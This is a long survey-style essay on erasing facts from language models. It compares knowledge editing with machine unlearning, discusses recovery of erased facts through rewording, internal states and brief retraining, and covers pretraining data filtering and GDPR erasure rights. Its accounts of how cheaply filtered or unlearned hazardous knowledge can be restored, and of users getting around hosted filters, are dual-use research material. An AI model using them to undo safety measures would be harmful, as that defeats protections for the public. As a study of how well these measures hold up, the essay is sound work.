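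Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then erased 55 relationships one at a time. Deep erasure of a relationship requires removing a set of facts. *Recall* is the share of that set that the method removed, and *accuracy* is the share of the other facts that survived. None of the four methods reached 0.8 on both. On Llama 2 7B, the best method that achieved a recall of 0.8 had an accuracy of 0.77, losing nearly a quarter of the other facts.

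Real inferences are less certain than these rules, since Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so a test with fixed rules can miss such leaks. For the same reason, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark of questions that need several steps of reasoning, covers more varied forms of inference.

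The strongest recent test uses two models released in 2026, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and facts about Harry Potter characters that they learned in pretraining. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 target facts for each model, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, and searched for chains of other facts that imply each one. They then compared three sets of facts to erase: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with a minimum cut of the supporting facts. The minimum cut is the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, where a fact has more weight if the model is more confident in it.

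The table shows results for negative preference optimization, a more stable method related to gradient ascent, with additional training on retained facts. *Chains broken* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model has lost at least one fact in every chain. *Neighbours kept* is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts erased | Qwen, chains broken | Qwen, neighbours kept | Gemma, chains broken | Gemma, neighbours kept |
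|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Erasing only the targets left many chains of supporting facts usable, especially in Gemma. Erasing all the supporting facts as well broke nearly all the chains but changed most of Gemma's answers about neighbouring facts. The minimum cut was a good compromise for Qwen and a weaker one for Gemma. The score measures what someone could deduce from the model's answers, since it depends on whether the model still holds the supporting facts, not on whether it draws the inference itself.

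The method also worked less well as the number of facts to erase grew. On Qwen, the average score for chains broken fell from 0.99 with 50 facts to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search found a smaller share of the chains for the additional facts.

Deep erasure is a stricter standard than matching a reference model. A reference model retrained without any sentence saying that Ron and Ginny are siblings would still learn who their parents are, and could infer from this that they are siblings. To make that fact impossible to infer, an editor has to remove other information that nobody asked to have removed.

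### Traces in the internal states

Someone who has a copy of the model can look at its internal states as well as its answers. An edit that changes the final answer may leave the old one visible in earlier layers. In the experiment with the "dummy" edits, Patil and colleagues found the old answer among 20 candidates from the intermediate layers 38% of the time, and with a single guess 18% of the time. MEMIT did worse than ROME, with a recovery rate of 89% on the zsRE dataset.

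They then changed the edit's objective to also remove the answer from the intermediate layers. This cut the share of answers recovered from the internal states from 38% to 2.4% for ROME on CounterFact, but the loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts rose from 3.8 to 6.3 points. Rewording the question still recovered 28% of the answers.

More recent work suggests that a model's internal states contain links that its answers omit. When Wang and colleagues read these states while looking for chains of supporting facts, they found 66% more valid chains in Gemma and 18% more in Qwen than a search based on answers alone. They did this before erasing anything, so the result does not measure what remains after erasure. However, an editor who lists supporting facts only by questioning the model will miss some.

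### A little further training

Brief further training can bring back facts that no longer appear in a model's answers. This is hard to test, because training on an erased fact would teach it even to a model that no longer stored it. Deeb and Roger therefore split the erased facts into two groups that give no information about each other, trained the model on one group, and tested it on the other. Correct answers about the second group then have to come mostly from information that was already in the weights.

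They used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal states on the unwanted topic. In each test, T had 628 facts and V had 157. One dataset paired events of the twentieth century with their years. The measure was:

Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

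For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept most of the model's other abilities. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, further training recovered most of the erased years.

Results differed for facts learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then erased them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. That is probably close to the minimum possible, because a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make erasure look more durable than it is for a real address learned in pretraining.

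A low recovery rate does not prove that a fact is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V. To check this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Further training raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can also uncover selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

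Newer methods resist further training better:

- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models first unlearned a tenth of a dataset and then trained again on a tenth of that material. The reference model regained little, and the best unlearned model stayed close to it throughout.
- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models trained to answer "I don't know" quickly recovered the erased content. Its own method resisted for longer but fell short of retraining.
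- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the fragility. Most methods mainly change the strongest directions in a model's internal states, which further training easily restores, and leave the weaker directions almost untouched. Its method targets the weaker ones and recovers less under further training.

An erased fact can come back even when nobody is trying to recover it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites studies in which training on material outside the forget set revived erased facts. The 2025 survey notes that quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, can also reactivate them. Many operators routinely quantize models, so an erasure needs testing on the compressed version too. The survey also found that most unlearning experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well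 their results apply to larger ones.

### When hiding a fact is enough

An edit *hides* a fact if the model stops giving it but the weights still carry it. It *removes* the fact if the weights carry no more information about it than a reference model's would. Methods that keep edits in a separate memory or in the prompt can only hide facts, because they leave the original weights unchanged. The same is true of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can leave such filters out, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

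Hiding a fact can be enough when people reach a model only through a service. The operator controls the memory, the prompt and the filters, and users can't inspect the internal states or train the weights. The operator can also limit how many questions, and so how many guesses, each user gets. Baser and colleagues note that a hosted service can enforce a standard input format, which the developer of a released model can't do. Users may still recover the fact by rewording a question or inferring it from retained facts, so the operator has to test for both.

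*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sorts methods into three levels: suppressing an answer, weakening its internal representation, and true forgetting, which means matching a retrained model. It describes suppression as sufficient for copyrighted text that a user might ask a model to reproduce. For personal information it recommends at least weakening the representation, and for hazardous knowledge it requires true forgetting, which none of the reviewed methods achieved.

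Hosting a model protects a hidden fact only while the operator keeps control of the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that users have also found easy ways around the filters of hosted models. Hiding is therefore better suited to facts whose occasional exposure would do limited harm, such as an outdated phone number, than to facts that could endanger someone.

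### Keeping a fact out from the start

The most durable results come from preventing a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the removed topic, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use information on the topic when it appeared in the prompt, and no defence withstood further training combined with documents in the prompt.

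Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the difference was about 30 times. Filtering mainly harmed performance in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, but token filtering harmed it less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

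In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the fifth of the corpus most related to medicine, then added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training. To test durability, they counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show the rise in loss on medical and biology questions compared with the unfiltered model, so a higher figure means worse answers.

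| Method | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Before the further training, RMU appears to be the most effective method, but it added little durability. Suppression during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold over filtering alone and did less damage to biology than RMU. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the model's training text.

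Recovery also costs little money. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model cost about $80 in computing. They estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 for someone who already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

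These figures measure something different from Deeb and Roger's recovery rate. Glarou and Jaggi, like Maiwald and colleagues, trained their models on the kind of material that the filter had removed, so much of the regained knowledge may come from the new data rather than from residue in the weights. The amount of training needed to relearn a dangerous subject matters because anyone can collect books and papers on it. It matters much less for a private address, since anyone who has the address to train on doesn't need the model.

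However, filtering is difficult to apply to a single fact. The experiments removed whole subjects, and the developer had to choose the subject before training began. A person who asks for an address to be removed after a model's release would have to wait for the next model, and any downloaded copies of the old weights would still contain it.

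## Whether erasing a fact is editing or unlearning

Researchers in knowledge editing and unlearning both work on erasing facts, but they test the result differently. Editing researchers start from a fact and check what the model answers. Unlearning researchers start from training data and compare the model with a reference model that never saw those data. If a woman asks for her address to be removed, the operator's choice of field determines which test they run, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

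### The standard definition of unlearning

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015 for systems that can quickly forget particular data and whatever they derived from it. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, which can require a company to delete someone's data after it has trained a model on that data. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model and try to match the result of retraining without the deleted data.

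Let D be the training data, F the forget set and D∖F the retain set, which is everything in D except F. Train is the training procedure, and Unlearn is the procedure that adjusts the trained model. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so each procedure can produce a range of models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition, which dates from 2021. Unlearn achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D and F and every set R of possible models:

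Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[Train(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two ranges of models are identical, which is called exact unlearning. Small values allow small differences. For example, suppose that 10% of retraining runs produce a model that answers "Leeds" when asked where the woman lives. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearning procedure must produce such a model with a probability between about 9.0% and 11.2%. A procedure whose models never answered "Leeds" would fail this test, as would one whose models always did.

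*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) allows other measures of closeness, on the weights or on the outputs, as long as they compare against retraining. The forget quality score in TOFU is such a measure, although it compares one unlearned model with one reference model rather than comparing two ranges of models.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this definition describes *untraining*, and that the word "unlearning" should mean something else. Their argument rests on the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a fixed set of examples. Learning means that the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining, then, removes the influence of particular examples, while unlearning in this narrower sense removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Each has its own reference model:

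Untraining F: match Train(D∖F)

Unlearning, in the narrower sense: match Train(D∖F_full)

F_full contains every example of the concept in the training data, and F may be only a sample of it. Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when F contains every example. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles but misses the star, because the training data contains many other circles but few stars. After unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

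How much untraining changes depends on how far the model relied on the examples. A standard measure, devised for classifiers and later extended to language models, is the memorisation score of an example x with the correct answer y:

Memorisation of x = Pr[f(x) = y, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x) = y, f trained on D∖{x}]

Suppose one web page gives the woman's address. The model answers "Leeds" with probability 0.70, and a model trained without the page does so with probability 0.12, so the page's score is the difference, 0.58. If a second page also gives the address, leaving out either page alone might lower the probability only to 0.65, a score of 0.05, although leaving out both would still lower it to 0.12. A similar difference, called cross-influence, measures how much an example affects the model's answers to other examples. Untraining an example that scores low on both measures should leave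 the model unchanged.

Methods that suit one goal can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on removing corrupted training data where methods that assume a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when given only some of them. They also describe a finding that gradient ascent and negative preference optimization stopped models from producing the target sentence, but some of the lost probability moved to paraphrases that stated the same fact. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. If the goal is to untrain one sentence, a reference model trained without it might well produce the paraphrases too.

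### Where a single fact falls

A single fact may or may not have a usable reference model, depending on how it entered the training data.

The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears in a great many documents. A model trained without one of them would be practically the same, so untraining that document should leave the model as it is. This is clearest with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model. Triantafillou and colleagues note that untraining one example from such a model requires no change, whereas unlearning the concept requires a large one. The protection also weakens as the number of examples grows. For k documents, the basic bound on ε becomes kε, so a strict ε of 0.01 for one document becomes 10 for a fact found in a thousand. At that value, the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of about 22,000, so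 the bound gives almost no protection.

Unlearning in the narrower sense would require F_full, the set of every document that states or implies the fact. Many documents imply that Paris is the capital without stating it, such as a report on an embassy or on a new president arriving at the Élysée Palace. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten the fact should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. These documents also contain other facts, so a model trained without them would know much less about French politics. Two people compiling F_full would choose different documents and get different reference models.

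Triantafillou and colleagues accept this limit. Their definition covers only concepts for which leaving out a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, go further and list requests to remove knowledge as having no retrained reference at all. Their example is a request to forget a public figure, which leaves unclear whether the person's actions and related events should go too.

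An address that appears on one known page is an easier case, because F and F_full are the same and there is a clear reference model. But the operator has to find the page, and few people outside the developer can search the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers working on large pretrained models often cannot tell which examples taught a behaviour, and that their forget sets may not come from the training data. The page may also contain other facts that nobody wants removed.

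Some false statements that a model generates have no source in its training data. If such a statement is that someone has a criminal conviction, the forget set is empty and the reference model is the original model. Doing nothing then satisfies the definition of unlearning, and the model can keep generating the false statement.

### Editing and unlearning compared

| | Knowledge editing | Untraining | Unlearning (narrower sense) |
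|---|---|---|---|
| What the request names | A fact and its new object | Particular training examples | A concept, shown by some examples |
| Measure of success | The model gives the requested answer, including to rewordings, and other answers stay the same | The model is close to the reference model | The model is close to the reference model |
| Reference | The requested answer and the original model | A model trained without the examples | A model trained without any example of the concept |
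| Failure that matters most | The model gives the old answer in ordinary use, or other facts change | The examples still affect the model | The concept survives in forms that the sample did not include |

Editing and unlearning in the narrower sense must both work beyond the examples supplied, editing on rewordings of a question and unlearning on other instances of the concept. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, the main difference is the standard each must meet. An edit has to produce particular outputs, whereas unlearning has to bring the whole model close to another model. They suggest that editing could also be judged against a reference model, one trained on the correct facts from the start.

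The two fields also disagree about what should happen to the model's other knowledge. Suppose the page with the woman's address was also the only source for her employer's name. An edit that erases the address should preserve locality by leaving the employer's name intact, but untraining the page should remove both. Yoon and colleagues draw the same conclusion about useful abilities. If a model improved at mathematics because its developer trained it on another company's solutions without permission, removing their influence must also remove the improvement, unless a model trained without them would have it too.

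Erasing a single fact combines editing and unlearning. The request names a fact, as in editing, but the main failure is that someone looking for the old answer can recover it, which is closer to the concerns of unlearning. For most facts, neither field has a reference model for comparison.

Benchmarks often hide this gap. Yoon and colleagues examined four unlearning benchmarks. TOFU supplies a retrained reference model, but several later studies that used TOFU left out the reference model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as success. MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one when testing for privacy leaks, but not when testing whether the model still knows the content. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, have no retrained reference, so Yoon and colleagues class both as tests of suppression.

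### The argument that erasure is an edit

Li and colleagues, who tested editing methods against unlearning methods, call unlearning a special case of editing. The case for this view needs three premises:

1. To remove a fact is to replace it with ∅.
2. A refusal such as "I don't know" is ∅.
3. If the model's answer has changed, the fact it holds has changed.

If all three are true, training a model to refuse a question removes the fact, and erasure needs no separate field.

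Zhang and colleagues include replacing a fact with ∅ in their definition of editing, and write that editing "goes beyond unlearning" because it can add and refine knowledge as well as remove it. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as a specialised branch of editing and cites two surveys in support, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The second survey holds that the two fields have different goals, because unlearning removes knowledge "without establishing new answer mappings". Zeng and colleagues also say that the two tasks make different demands, and that editing methods built for a few facts cause severe forgetting when applied to many.

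Other researchers also separate removal from replacement. Triantafillou and colleagues attribute the distinction to *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), whose definition of unlearning requires removing both the influence of the target and the abilities that came with it. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2024) presents a method for removing facts in bulk. It describes adding and removing factual relations as fundamentally different, and predicts that methods designed for adding facts will be less effective at removing them.

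Erasing a fact can be written as replacing it with ∅, but ∅ means something different in erasure than in insertion. In an insertion, it stands for the state of a model that lacks the fact, and such a model usually guesses. In an erasure, Li and colleagues define ∅ as a set of sentences telling the user "I don't know", one for each question. A model erased this way is therefore not in the state from which an insertion begins. Neither meaning covers a relation that has no object in the world. If someone has never married, for example, a model that knows this should answer that they have no spouse.

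Li and colleagues treat a refusal as ∅ because, they argue, a successfully unlearned model should respond as the original model does to something it never saw. Developers typically train chat models to admit ignorance in that situation. Since the argument depends on how the original model behaves, it holds only for models that usually admit ignorance about people they know nothing about.

Yoon and colleagues reject the general claim. They treat refusal as a policy about when a model should decline to answer, and point out that a retrained model may instead give partly correct answers or plausible false ones. The reference model in TOFU, for example, partly reproduced answers it had never seen. A refusal can therefore stand in for ∅ with some models and questions, but each case needs checking.

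The most serious problem is with the premise that a changed answer means a changed fact. This premise follows from the field's definition of an edit as a change in the model's output, and testers mostly have only outputs to go on. Hossain and Kagal, who adapted editing methods for unlearning, describe those methods as redirecting inputs to a new target instead of removing the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* attributes this to tracing, which finds the place where a fact is most prominent but not every place that carries its influence. Tan and Gong similarly distinguish erasing an ability from masking its output. Their example is a model that refuses to name something but still reveals knowledge of it through indirect reasoning.

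The recovery experiments described earlier settle the question for most current methods, because they recovered answers that the models had stopped giving. An advocate of editing could reply that "answer" should include anything that can be extracted by any means. The premise would then be true, but ROME, AlphaEdit and training on refusals would all fail under that definition, and editing would have the same standard as unlearning.

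The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a request to erase a fact has the form of an edit, and that editing methods are a reasonable place to start. It does not show that a model that passes an editing test has lost the fact.

### Deleting data and controlling behaviour

Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "machine unlearning" for deletion defined by a dataset, where someone specifies the forget set exactly and compares the result with retraining. They class everything else as behaviour control, defined by a policy about what a model should or should not output. They divide these methods into five groups: lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling internal representations, editing, training on refusals, and applying filters or prompts when the model runs. On this view, erasing a fact is usually behaviour control, because someone has to choose which implied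 statements the erasure covers.

This proposal and that of Triantafillou and colleagues, both from 2026, use "unlearning" for different things. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call unlearning, and "unlearning" for what Yoon and colleagues would mostly call control of behaviour. The two groups largely agree about the underlying distinction, but a reader who meets "unlearning" in a new paper cannot tell from the word alone which guarantee it refers to.

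Researchers have classified a well-known 2023 experiment in different ways. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a model to stop producing content related to Harry Potter. Triantafillou and colleagues give this as an example of untraining, while Yoon and colleagues list it under editing because the method trains the model on replacement text. Liu and colleagues describe its target as all Harry Potter content, including what the model learned from blog posts and news articles, which is closer to removing a concept.

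Tan and Gong, by contrast, want to use the word more broadly. They argue that regulators, business customers and ordinary users cannot see the training data, so they can only describe the knowledge they want removed. In their example, an invented carmaker retires a model of car and asks for an image-recognition system to forget it while still recognising cars in general. Their account accurately describes most requests to erase a fact but, as they acknowledge, leaves open how to test whether the erasure succeeded.

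Other researchers want to combine the two fields. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) criticises papers for treating editing and unlearning as separate problems despite their overlap, and studies both on the same structured facts. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) extends editing from single facts to everything a model holds about a person or thing, because editing facts one at a time suppresses them under some wordings but not others. The survey on cyber defence suggests using editing to find where a model holds the knowledge and unlearning to determine how to remove it. The experiments of Hase and colleagues count against that plan, because the location that tracing gave for a fact barely helped to predict where an edit would succeed.

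### Rectification and erasure in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats correction and erasure as separate rights. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, which corresponds to modifying a fact, and incomplete data completed where the purpose of the processing calls for it, which corresponds to inserting one. Article 17 lets people have personal data erased on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that are no longer needed. It has exceptions, such as freedom of expression, so a politician could not normally use it to remove a true and newsworthy fact.

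Researchers usually present privacy requests as the standard example of untraining, in which a user withdraws data and the developer removes its influence. This fits a person who supplied the data, such as a patient whose records a hospital used for training, but it fits less well when other people published the information. The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identifiable person, whoever wrote it down. Yoon and colleagues accept that if an address also appears in data the developer may lawfully use, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it. A person who asked for the address to be removed would then see no improvement, so she needs an erasure that covers the fact itself and the other documents that state it.

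Regulators have begun to apply these rights to models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. This resembles the test with a limited budget for recovering a fact, and is much stricter than checking a few questions. The opinion also mentions unlearning techniques as a possible response to complaints that a model has memorised someone's data. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and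 outputs and not to the model.

France's authority, the CNIL, gave more practical advice in February 2025. It recommends that developers retrain the model if they still have the data and the effort is proportionate, and accepts that they may do this periodically to handle several requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts other measures, such as filters on the system's output. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have made requests, partly because a blacklist could reveal who they are.

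### False statements, copyright and dangerous knowledge

When a model makes a false statement about a person, that person usually wants a correction. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The following month, the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce reported that OpenAI suggested erasure to users when correction was not technically feasible. The GDPR allows both remedies, since its accuracy principle requires controllers to see that inaccurate data are "erased or rectified without delay". But erasure may do little for someone whom a model has falsely called a criminal, because readers could take the model's refusal to discuss their record as confirmation.

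Some researchers blur the two rights. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy technology, Oualha (2025) defines knowledge unlearning as dismissing outdated or incorrect information and, in the same passage, ties it to the right to be forgotten. But a private fact may be accurate and so need no replacement, unlike an outdated one. Erasure can also create a need for correction, because a model may name the wrong employer for someone once the real one is erased. Yoon and colleagues describe such errors as an expected consequence of removing information.

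Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it, so a copyright claim seldom requires anyone to erase a fact. A novelist may want a model to stop reproducing passages, which requires controlling its behaviour, or may object that the developer trained on the book at all. Only the second complaint calls for untraining, which allows the model to still know the plot if it learned it from reviews. Copyright and licensing disputes suit the standard definition of unlearning better than most privacy requests do, because the disputed texts form a clear forget set.

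Removing a particular manual won't stop a model from helping with a weapon if other documents teach the same steps, so the source of dangerous knowledge hardly matters. Triantafillou and colleagues accordingly class removing such knowledge as unlearning in their narrower sense. They warn against checking the removal with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular examples were in the training data, because a model could pass and still have the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues class the removal as policy, because someone has to decide whether to block only instructions for building a weapon or also the chemistry behind them.

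When the goal is to make a model safe, effects that spread beyond the request can be welcome. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to unlearn instructions for theft could also make it less able to explain how to build a bomb. Someone editing a single fact about a burglary would count a similar side effect as a failure of locality.
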